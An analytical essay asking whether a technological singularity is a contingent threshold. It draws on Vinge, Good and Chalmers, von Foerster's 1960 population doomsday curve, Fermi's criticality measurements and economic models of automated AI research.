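# Whether a technological singularity is a contingent threshold that exists only when crossed

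## What it means to call a singularity a contingent threshold

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point beyond which humans can no longer control or predict technical change, usually because machines are improving themselves. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the word in print in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about ever faster progress and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the word its present meaning in a 1983 magazine piece and a 1993 conference paper.

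Much of the writing on the technological singularity is about when it will arrive and how people might survive it. A less familiar claim is that a singularity is a contingent threshold, meaning that it need not happen and that it exists only if someone crosses it.

The claim has no standard source. Its two halves come from different writers, most of whom were arguing about something else, so each half should be judged separately.

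Whether a singularity is contingent matters because, if it is bound to come, people can affect only when it comes and what it is like. Vinge (1993) took roughly this position in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Progress would continue, he argued, even if every government understood the threat and feared it. In his view, people could still set the initial conditions, but he compared this to starting an avalanche, where it may be unclear which nudge is the right one.

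If a singularity is contingent, whether to have one is an open question, and a ban might work or fail. The statistician I. J. Good, who made the best-known argument for the idea, thought that human survival depended on building a superhuman machine early, so anyone who agrees with him would see the possibility that a singularity never happens as a danger.

### Three uses of the word

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded, complained that people mash several different ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three schools of thought, which differ on where the threshold lies and whether there is one.

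One use of "singularity" refers to runaway growth, in which technology speeds up its own development until technological advances "virtually explode", as Hutter writes in *Can Intelligence Explode?*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the usual representative of this view. He extrapolates the steady doubling of computing power and arrives at a singularity in 2045. But steady doubling has no threshold, because an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere. Any reason for treating one point on it as special has to come from something other than the curve.

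Some growth equations have a finite-time singularity, a date at which the solution becomes infinite. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives an example that goes back to Yudkowsky and, before him, to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that machines of human ability design processors, and that computing speed doubles for every two years of work as the machines experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and the next three. The series $2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots$ adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers does not expect speed to become infinite, because there are physical limits, but he thinks it unlikely that human thinking is anywhere near them.

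A second use, Vinge's, is about prediction. To know what a superhuman mind would do, you would have to be at least as clever as it is, just as you must play at a chess program's level to know where it will move. We therefore cannot predict the future beyond the arrival of such minds. People often call this limit an event horizon, after the boundary of a region in space from which no light escapes. Where the limit falls depends on the forecaster as much as on the machine, so two forecasters of unequal ability could place it at different dates.

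The remaining use is the intelligence explosion, which Good (1965) argued for in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and progress would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good also concluded that machines would design all later machines, but he declined to guess on what principles.

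Good's argument has two gaps. One is that it moves from what a machine could do to what would happen. Chalmers adds the missing condition in his restatement, where a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows if every machine in turn does what it is capable of. This condition is one reason to call a singularity contingent.

The other gap is about the size of the steps. Suppose the first machine gains ten points on some scale of ability, its successor five more, the next two and a half, and so on, halving each time. Every machine is more capable than the one before it, but the total gain never reaches twenty. Yudkowsky's strong version of the thesis closes this gap by assuming that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

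Yudkowsky's central point is that these schools support each other in their modest forms and contradict each other in their strong ones. Someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, predicts what Vinge thought unpredictable and assumes a steady pace where Good expected a jump. "The singularity is contingent" is therefore at least three different claims. If computing power kept doubling but no machine ever designed a better machine, there would be growth without an explosion. Vinge would not call that a singularity, because he considered superhuman intellect essential to one.

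### Contingent, inevitable, and inevitable if

"Contingent" also has more than one sense. In metaphysics, a state of affairs is contingent if it is possible but not necessary. Historians use the word more narrowly, for an outcome that depended on particular choices or accidents, so that a small earlier change would have led to a different one.

An event can be metaphysically contingent without being historically contingent. The Sun will one day burn out, which is metaphysically contingent because the laws of nature might have been different, but not historically contingent, because nobody's decisions will affect it. Only the historical sense is worth arguing over for the singularity, since practically every event is metaphysically contingent, and Vinge could agree that the singularity is too without giving up anything he cared about.

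Conditional inevitability falls between "bound to happen" and "might not happen". It means that something is bound to happen *given* some stated condition, such as that research continues. In the standard example, Chalmers concludes that there will be superintelligence "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Prinz (2013), a critic, summarizes this as the claim that the singularity is "inevitable barring defeaters".

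It is tempting to hear only the word "inevitable" in that phrase. But from

$$\Box(C \rightarrow S)$$

The claim $\Box(C \to S)$ (necessarily, if the condition $C$ holds, there is a singularity $S$) does not imply $\Box S$ (necessarily, there is a singularity). That would also require $\Box C$, the premise that the condition itself is bound to hold. If a war or a treaty could end the research, then $C$ is contingent, and the conditional alone leaves $S$ contingent too. A person can therefore believe everything Chalmers says about inevitability and still believe that a singularity need not happen.

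Vinge's formula, "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", is also a conditional. Chalmers makes exceptions for disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention, while Vinge makes one only for impossibility, because he thinks competition will defeat any attempt at restraint. Their disagreement about how robust $C$ is therefore concerns history and politics, not logic. Vinge also wasn't certain that a singularity was possible. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

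*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the philosopher Vincent Müller's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, first published in 2020, lists three reasons a singularity might not happen: it may be conceptually impossible, it may be practically impossible, or it "may just not happen because of contingent events", such as people actively preventing it.

- Conceptual impossibility would mean that the idea does not hang together. Müller observes that Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity on which every agent has a rank. If there is no such quantity, "far more intelligent than any human" has no clear meaning, and Chalmers admits that his argument as he first states it needs the assumption. (Growth in raw computing power would be untouched.)
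- Practical impossibility would mean that the idea is coherent and the world does not allow it. Vinge described a case. A minority at a workshop in 1992 suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which might put the hardware of the day ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. Engineers would then fail to automate the work of designing ever more complex chips, the hardware curves would flatten, and nothing would ever "wake up".
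- Contingent events are what is left: the thing could happen, and something that might have gone otherwise stops it.

Only the last item on Müller's list makes a singularity contingent in the historical sense. Sceptics who call the singularity a myth agree that it need not happen, but if they are right because it is impossible, then it is not contingent. Calling a singularity contingent is therefore a stronger claim than it looks, because it implies that a singularity is possible both in concept and in practice.

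Müller revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry in 2026. It now mentions only the debate over whether a singularity is possible "conceptually or practically", and no longer includes the words about contingent events. He rewrote much of the entry at the same time, so I would not draw any conclusions from the omission.

### The threshold and the crossing

If a dam's reservoir holds forty million cubic metres, any more water than that will go over the top. The engineers knew this limit before the first rain fell, and it would remain true even if the valley stayed dry for two hundred years and somebody then took the dam down. The flood, however, does not exist until the day water goes over the top.

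The capacity is a threshold condition, meaning a state of affairs that sets something off if it is reached and that people can state even if it never is. The flood is the crossing. For an intelligence explosion, the threshold condition would be roughly the one that Good and Yudkowsky describe, in which machines design better machines and each improvement leads on average to more than one other. Good stated his part of it in 1965, when no machine came close to meeting it.

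Distinguishing the condition for a singularity from whether it has been met clears up some confusion about failed forecasts. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so his forecast was wrong, but that is not evidence about the condition itself.

The phrase "contingent threshold" can mean two things. In the simpler case, only the crossing is contingent. Facts about computation fix the condition for a singularity, and whether anyone meets it depends on history. But the condition may itself depend on what people have built. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions by the feedback loops that drive them: AI that improves AI software; AI that improves software and chip technology; and AI that improves both of these and chip production. A software loop too weak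 to produce runaway progress by itself might do so once people have also automated chip design. In that case there are several thresholds, and which of them is within reach depends on what firms and governments have decided to automate.

### Three readings of "exists only when crossed"

The second half of the claim, that a singularity exists only when crossed, is harder to interpret. It could mean at least three things.

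On the *event reading*, "the singularity" means the crossing. It exists only if the crossing occurs, but the same is true of any event, such as a flood or a wedding, so we learn nothing about singularities in particular.

On the *hindsight reading*, the threshold exists beforehand, but nobody can locate it until someone has crossed it. For example, an old earth dam that no one ever surveyed will fail at some water level, but people learn that level only when the dam fails.

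On the *creation reading*, there is no threshold before the crossing, not even a possible one. The crossing makes it true that there was something to cross. No ordinary dam works like this, and the reading takes some work even to understand.

The hindsight reading has some intuitive support. Vinge expected the precipitating event to surprise perhaps even the researchers involved, who would think they were just "tweaking some parameters". The Extropians, an early transhumanist group, circulated an FAQ that defined the singularity as the time when technological development is at its fastest, just before it starts to slow. This old definition fits the reading almost perfectly, because nobody can identify that time while development is still speeding up, and even after it slows, a faster period may lie ahead. Yudkowsky dismisses the definition because it comes with no argument about why such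 a moment would matter.

Failing to notice a threshold is different from being unable to find it. Vinge's surprised researchers might have been careless, or might have lacked a measurement that someone else could have made. The hindsight reading is interesting only if no measurement available beforehand could have revealed the threshold. Some people who believe they are already inside a singularity do not think there was a threshold to miss. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, but described it as one continuous exponential with no single tipping point.

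Unlike the other readings, the creation reading fits badly with the first half of the claim. Calling a singularity contingent means that it may or may not happen, and so that it is possible now. But if there is not even a possible threshold until someone crosses it, there is nothing yet that may or may not happen. Anyone who adopts this reading has to give up one half of the claim or explain how an event can become contingent after the fact. It would also be hard to base any precaution on this reading, because nobody can plan to avoid a line that is not yet possible.

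The hindsight and creation readings are hard to tell apart by evidence, because on both readings nobody can identify the threshold before it is crossed. If the hindsight reading is right, people can say afterwards that the level was there all along, and perhaps work out what it was, whereas if the creation reading is right, the claim that the level existed was false until the crossing made it true.

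The cases ahead will test these two readings. They range from a population forecast that named a day in November 2026 to the silence of the sky, which the economist Robin Hanson attributes to a Great Filter, some step that makes visible civilisations extremely improbable. If people computed a threshold in advance and then crossed it about where they expected, that case would count against both readings as general claims about thresholds. If they found the threshold only by crossing it, the case would favour the hindsight reading, but the creation reading would still need its own argument.

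## The population singularity predicted for 13 November 2026

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" appeared in the journal *Science* on 4 November 1960. In it, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population, and the curve became infinite late in 2026. This is a finite-time singularity in the strict sense, and its date has now passed.

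Biologists usually assume that growth per head slows as a population becomes more crowded, because its members compete for food and space. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply quickly and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his colleagues suspected that people are different because they can communicate and form coalitions. Coalitions can grow food and fight disease better than individuals can, and a larger population might form more effective ones. Growth per head would then rise with population. Von Foerster's team modelled this growth rate as $a_0N^{1/k}$, where $N$ is the population, and estimated the constants $a_0$ and $k$ from data.

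They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and excluded any that they suspected of merely repeating another. The best fit was

$$N(t) = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where $t$ is the calendar year. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. The fitted date had a margin of five and a half years either way, so naming a single day was a joke. As the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

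### Why the curve becomes infinite

In exponential growth, every thousand people add the same number of new people each year, however many people there already are:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN, \qquad N(t) = N_0e^{rt}$$

The population doubles at fixed intervals, about every 35 years if $r$ is 2%. It eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date.

Now suppose that growth per head is itself proportional to the population. Total growth is then proportional to the square of the population:

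$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N^2}{C}$$

where $C$ is a constant. Divide both sides by $N^2$. The left side becomes $\frac{1}{N^2}\frac{dN}{dt}$, which is the rate at which $1/N$ falls, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{N}\right) = -\frac{1}{C}$$

This means that $1/N$ drops by the same amount every year. A quantity that falls in a straight line reaches zero on some date, $t_s$. Therefore $1/N = (t_s - t)/C$, and turning both sides upside down gives

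$$N(t) = \frac{C}{t_s - t}$$

The population is a constant divided by the time remaining. Mathematicians call this curve a hyperbola, and it becomes infinite at $t_s$.

For example, let $C$ be 180 billion, close to the fitted value, and start with 3 billion people in 1960. The time remaining is 180/3, or 60 years. The population reaches 6 billion when 30 years remain, 12 billion when 15 remain, and 24 billion when 7.5 remain. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's example of ever faster processors, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 60 years. An exponential curve with the same starting population and initial growth rate would reach only about 8.2 billion in that time.

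Any power of $N$ above 1 in the growth term, not only a square, produces an infinity at a finite date. The 1960 fit implied a power of about 2.01. A power of exactly 1 does not produce an infinity at a finite date, and some growth equations for AI research depend on the same distinction.

### The first objections

Under the heading *Doomsday*, *Science* printed an exchange between Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961) and von Foerster and his co-authors. The historian Alan MacEachern reports in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) that critics called the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and that von Foerster and his co-authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusion. It was hard to tell how serious anyone was. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern says von Foerster wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter, learned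 at the last moment that the letter was a joke, and hurried to revise his answer.

The paper seriously argued that people could use their talent for cooperation to hold their numbers steady, through a control mechanism it called a "peoplo-stat". The proposal would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family.

Some demographers objected that a human population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). This is correct, so the curve must fail before it reaches infinity. But each doubling takes half the time remaining before the predicted date, so the doubling time drops below nine months only in the last year and a half, from about May 2025. By then the formula already gives some 120 billion people. The objection therefore has little bearing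 on the formula's predictions for the 1970s or even the 2010s.

Harold Dorn wrongly predicted in *Science* in 1962 that events would prove the forecast unreliable in record time. The economist Javier Birchenall revisited the forecast in *Science* in October 2026, and Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his finding that hyperbolic growth "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which were too low through the 1960s and 1970s.

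### When growth left the curve

On 13 November 2026, researchers met in Vienna for a "Doomsday Conference", where many of them laughed at the forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026). The table below compares the formula with the population milestones in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). For 2025, it uses the United Nations estimate for 2024, about 8.2 billion, given in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

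| Year | Formula, at start of year (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | about 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |
| 2025 | 96 | about 8.2 |

For thirty years after the paper appeared, the actual population exceeded the formula's predictions. SciTechDaily says it fell behind around 1993, while the mathematician Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was still ahead in 1994. Other papers date the divergence from the curve much earlier. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) places its start in the 1960s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) describes it as evident from the late 1970s.

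Much of this disagreement disappears when population size and growth rate are considered separately. On the 1960 curve, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years remaining, or about 1.6% in 1963. Real growth peaked that year at about 2.3%, so the population was pulling ahead of the curve just as its growth rate stopped rising. The formula's rate kept rising and reached 2% in 1977. The real rate was about 2% in the early 1970s and falling, according to figures in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial* (2018), so the two rates crossed during that decade. The population stayed above the curve until the early 1990s. By 2020 the formula required growth of 14% a year, six times the real peak in 1963.

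The feedback behind the curve had therefore failed three years after publication, although the forecast continued to look accurate for another thirty years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right".

The economic demographer Dean Spears explains in the same article that populations had boomed because more children survived, thanks to better nutrition, sanitation and the germ theory of disease, not because people were having many more of them. Once nearly every child survives, growth can keep accelerating only if people have more children. Instead they had fewer, as more of them moved to cities and more women gained education, paid work and contraception, so growth slowed. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, roughly the cut that the paper had called for.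 The United Nations projects that the population will peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, according to The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026).

Newer curves can also make wrong predictions. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.8 billion by 2062, but Popular Science already puts the population at around 8.3 billion. The excess may partly reflect Yakovenko's use of World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's. However, the UN expects the population to peak more than fifty years after 2030.

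### Accelerating technology, or bad data

A forecast can fail even if its account of the past is right. Several later writers kept the hyperbola as a description of history and explained it by technology. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that a larger population has more inventors, that everyone can use their ideas, and that better technology lets the land support more people, including still more inventors.

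Yakovenko derives the hyperbola from a similar mechanism. Let $F$ stand for the achievements of civilisation, such as knowledge, technology and infrastructure. The growth rate of the population is proportional to $F$, while $F$ grows in proportion both to itself and to the number of people adding to it:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{F}{C_F}N, \qquad \frac{dF}{dt} = \frac{N}{C}F$$

where $C_F$ and $C$ are constants. It follows that $F/C_F$ and $N/C$ always rise by equal amounts, so the difference between them is a constant, $1/T$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

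$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N}{T} + \frac{N^2}{C}$$

Growth is nearly exponential while the population is small and the first term dominates, then becomes hyperbolic as the population grows and the squared term becomes larger than the first.

World output offers some support for this kind of explanation. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* reports that output rose more steeply than population from year 1 to 1973, roughly as a constant divided by the square of the time remaining. Output would grow this way if output per head rose in proportion to population.

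The essayist Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that technological progress depended on a growing supply of people, so the slowdown in population growth in the 1960s cancelled a singularity that had been on its way. He adds that AI might revive the singularity by turning money directly into researchers.

All of this depends on ancient population figures, which are weak because nobody counted the people of the ancient world. For the time of Christ, the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people, whereas Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, start from an estimate of about 300 million. A single miss of that size would have pushed the typical error well above the 7% that von Foerster and his colleagues reported, so their ancient figures must have been much lower than Johansen and Sornette's. Johansen and Sornette also describe a long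 early stretch in which growth alternated with decline. A couple of dozen estimates spread over two thousand years can easily miss such reversals and make the rise look smoother than it was.

The data do not fix the date well either, because a later date with a larger exponent can fit about as well. Johansen and Sornette tried dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000 and found exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14 respectively. Their best estimate was 2052, give or take ten years. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* (rf.mokslasplius.lt) gets a reasonable fit with a date around 2100. This flexibility makes the hyperbola hard to refute. *Hominid evolution* (2010) used a later date to argue that no significant deviation from the formula was yet clearly observable, although the growth rate had peaked almost half a century earlier.

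The most damaging evidence comes from Yakovenko, who otherwise defends the hyperbola. Using modern estimates back to 10,000 BCE, he finds that the 1960 pattern holds only from about 1700. The earlier data follow a slower curve that becomes infinite in 3130. Von Foerster and his colleagues had claimed that Elizabeth I could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years. On Yakovenko's figures, a forecaster as late as 1700 would have predicted it about eleven centuries too late. Birchenall gives an example of the opposite error, in which someone in 200 BCE who extrapolated from Neolithic growth would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000.

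If population growth changed course around 1700, the smooth acceleration over two thousand years is partly an illusion, and the evidence for a feedback loop between people and ideas comes mainly from three exceptional centuries. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, which would still make technology the cause. But Alexander's claim that the singularity was cancelled holds only if the feedback loop was strong enough to continue. Spears thinks there was never any reason to expect it to continue, because the gains in survival could happen only once.

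### An infinity in the equation

According to the subtitle of the 1960 paper, population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. The mathematics was sound, so the singularity was conditionally inevitable. But a population cannot be infinite, so the condition was certain to fail before that date. The population singularity was therefore impossible rather than contingent, and only the timing and manner of the failure were open. Growth could have ended in famine or war, but it slowed mostly because families became smaller.

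The infinity came from extending the equation past the point where it described anything. For example, *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to another growth equation. The approximation is good only while the feedback term is small, and that term becomes large near the singularity. The full equation grows even faster, so using it would change the date of the infinity but not prevent it.

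The hyperbola specifies a date, but it has no critical population size comparable to a dam's capacity. The next doubling always takes half the remaining time, whether the population is 300 million or 3 billion. The curve depended on the per-capita growth rate continuing to rise with population. Once that stopped, there was no threshold left for the world to cross in November 2026.

It is less clear how far the slowdown in population growth was itself contingent. Nautilus reports that Birchenall thinks von Foerster mistook the historically contingent demographic features of his time for permanent ones. Spears believes that birth rates would probably have fallen even without China's one-child policy or India's forced sterilisations. If he is right, the slowdown did not depend on those policies, and perhaps not on any particular decision. Yakovenko suggests more generally that growth cannot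 keep accelerating once its timescale is as short as a human life. The timing fits, since the predicted singularity was 66 years away in 1960, but he argues by analogy with turbulence in fluids and does not identify a demographic cause.

The real turning point was 1963, when the population growth rate peaked, and Cohen says that nobody knew it at the time. The Extropians called this kind of moment a singularity. Demographers could not have confirmed the peak in 1963, however carefully they counted, because it depended on the rate never going higher afterwards.

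## Nuclear criticality and the feedback condition in AI research

The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor faced an easier threshold than the demographers of 1963, because they could work out where it was before they reached it. Their reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a stack of graphite and uranium that first sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942. Enrico Fermi (1952), who led the experiment, described it in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a wartime report that the US government declassified in late 1951.

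When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Fermi assumed an average of about 2.2 per fission. Some of these split other nuclei, and the rest escape or are absorbed by the surrounding material. The Nuclear Museum defines the multiplication factor, $k$, as the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another one. If $k$ is 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to 900 more, then 810, and the chain dies out. If $k$ is 1.1, they lead to 1,100, then 1,210, and the reaction grows. At exactly 1 the reaction holds steady, and physicists call the pile critical.

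A large pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons than a small one, because it has less surface for its volume. The builders could therefore raise $k$ by adding layers. In earlier experiments they had estimated what $k$ would be for each arrangement of uranium and graphite if the pile were infinitely large. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Henry Smyth's official account of the bomb project, gives 1.07 for uranium metal and 1.03 to 1.04 for uranium oxide. These values are above 1, so a large enough pile would go critical, and the builders needed to know how large.

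### Predicting the critical layer

Uranium nuclei occasionally split by themselves, so even a pile well below the threshold contains some neutrons. Suppose that $S$ neutrons appear this way in each generation. Each has on average $k$ descendants in the next generation, $k^2$ in the one after, and so on. When $k$ is below 1, the total settles at

$$S(1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots) = \frac{S}{1-k}$$

The pile multiplies its natural neutrons by 10 when $k$ is 0.9, by 100 when it is 0.99, and by 1,000 when it is 0.999. As $k$ approaches 1, the neutron level grows without bound. The reciprocal of the level falls in a straight line to zero at the same point, which makes that point easier to predict than it would be from the steeply rising curve. Von Foerster's curve has the same property, since $1/N$ falls in a straight line to zero on doomsday.

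Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity, $A$. Even if the material were only just good enough to go critical at infinite size, $A$ would have risen as the pile grew, in proportion to the square of the pile's effective radius, $R$. Fermi therefore tracked $R^2/A$, which would have stayed constant for such material but falls to zero as a pile approaches criticality.

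| Layers built | Activity of the foil, $A$ (counts per minute) | $R^2/A$ |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the last two rows reaches zero between layers 55 and 56, and Fermi placed the critical point at about layer 56. A line through the first two rows reaches zero at layer 49, about seven layers too early, so the forecast got better as the pile grew.

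The original design was much less accurate than the measurements. According to Smyth, the pile reached critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required, because the earlier experiments had given values of $k$ that were too low. The builders had been unsure that the pile would work, so they built it inside a tent of rubberised balloon cloth that would let them pump out the air if it fell short.

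They also took care not to cross the threshold by accident. Well before the pile reached the critical layer, they put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in it. Any one strip was enough to keep $k$ below 1. Once a day they took the strips out, with precautions, to see how close they were.

On 1 December the builders laid the pile's 57th and last layer. Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson then measured the activity and, according to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, were certain that the pile would sustain a reaction with the control rods out. The next day Fermi ordered the last rod pulled out another twelve inches and told the physicist Arthur Compton, "This is going to do it." With all the cadmium rods out, $k$ was about 1.0006. The reaction reached half a watt before the safety rods stopped it.

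This case counts against both the hindsight reading and the creation reading as general claims about thresholds. On the evening of 1 December, before anyone had crossed the threshold, Zinn and Anderson knew that it existed and how to cross it. The crossing was also contingent in the ordinary historical sense, since somebody had to pull out the rod. The position of the critical layer depended on human choices too. It was layer 56 with the graphite and uranium they used, and would have been lower with purer materials.

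The crossing was gradual because a small percentage of neutrons appear some time after the fission that produces them, which slows the reaction near the threshold. With all the cadmium out, the intensity doubled about once a minute. With one of the control strips a centimetre beyond its critical position, Fermi found that the corresponding time was about four hours.

### Turing's supercritical minds

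Alan Turing applied this threshold to thinking in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He was answering Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On this view, he suggested, an idea given to a machine is like a neutron entering a nuclear pile below critical size, where it causes a disturbance that dies away. In a large enough pile, the disturbance would keep growing.

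Turing thought most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. A "smallish proportion" are supercritical, and one idea may lead such a mind to a whole theory. He thought animals' minds were very definitely subcritical, and asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. He offered no proof, and described this passage and the one after it as "recitations tending to produce belief".

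Turing's comparison is about ideas within a single mind, and Good's argument about machines that design better machines came fifteen years later. Turing's comparison also lacks a unit like the neutron, because nobody has agreed how to count ideas or how to tell one large idea from three small ones. Economists who study AI research avoid this problem by measuring what the ideas achieve.

### The feedback condition for software

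AI software improves when researchers find ways to get the same result from less computing power. Economists describe this with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technical progress in general. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, writes it as

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

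Here $A$ is the efficiency of the software, $E$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is the return to effort at any one time. If $\lambda$ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers. Effort is then proportional to efficiency, $E = cA$, and substituting this into the equation gives

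$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This equation has a finite-time singularity whenever the power of $A$ is above 1, just as the population equation did for the power of $N$. The power of $A$ is above 1 when the feedback parameter $r = \lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. If software efficiency and research effort grow steadily together, $r$ is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Once research is automated, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the effort, so growth accelerates if that leads to more than one further doubling of efficiency.

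For example, suppose efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year. If $\lambda - \beta = 0.2$, then $dA/dt = A^{1.2}$, so $A = (1 - 0.2t)^{-5}$, which becomes infinite after five years. If $\lambda - \beta = -0.2$, then $A = (1 + 0.2t)^5$, which never becomes infinite in finite time.

| Years | $\lambda - \beta = 0.2$ | $\lambda - \beta = 0$ | $\lambda - \beta = -0.2$ |
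|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 5 | infinite | 148 | 32 |

The value of $r$ determines whether a singularity occurs, but not when. If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.4, then $r$ is 1.5 and the singularity occurs after five years. If $\lambda$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.2, then $r$ is still 1.5, but the singularity occurs after ten years.

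Software differs from the pile in two ways. A subcritical chain of neutrons dies out, whereas software with $r$ below 1 keeps improving, but at a falling rate. In the example it is still growing by 50% a year when the other curve becomes infinite. The reaction in a pile with a constant $k$ above 1 grows exponentially, like the middle column of the table, which for software is the borderline case. So crossing the threshold in a pile makes growth possible, while crossing it in software would make existing growth speed up. Software that is improving quickly may therefore still be below its threshold.

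### Limits on computing power and experiments

The condition $r > 1$ assumes that progress depends only on thinking. AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes computing power. Epoch AI warns that the case for a software singularity is weaker than the simple model implies unless better software greatly reduces the computing power these experiments need.

How much this changes the result depends on how easily thinking can substitute for experiments. Suppose a 1% increase in artificial researchers raises total research effort by a third of 1%, while experiments account for the other two thirds. If computing power for experiments is fixed, the exponent $\lambda$ in the growth equation becomes $\lambda/3$, and growth accelerates only if $r$ is above 3. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill discuss estimates of this kind in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs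 experiments* (2025). According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, allowing for experiments cuts the effective return about threefold, to below 1.

If thinking and experiments cannot replace each other at all, every new idea needs its own experiment. Extra researchers then add nothing once all the computing power is in use, and no value of $r$ would be high enough for an explosion. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to estimate how far one can replace the other, but their findings were inconclusive.

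*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes several other bottlenecks. Data might run short. AI might do some parts of research well but lack the judgement to choose promising questions, in which case human researchers would limit the speed of progress. Better algorithms might also help only in larger training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past progress in algorithms has been faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm adds nothing without more computing power for training, so progress stops if computing power stops growing. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models only because they were building ever larger models, and might have found others if computing power had been fixed.

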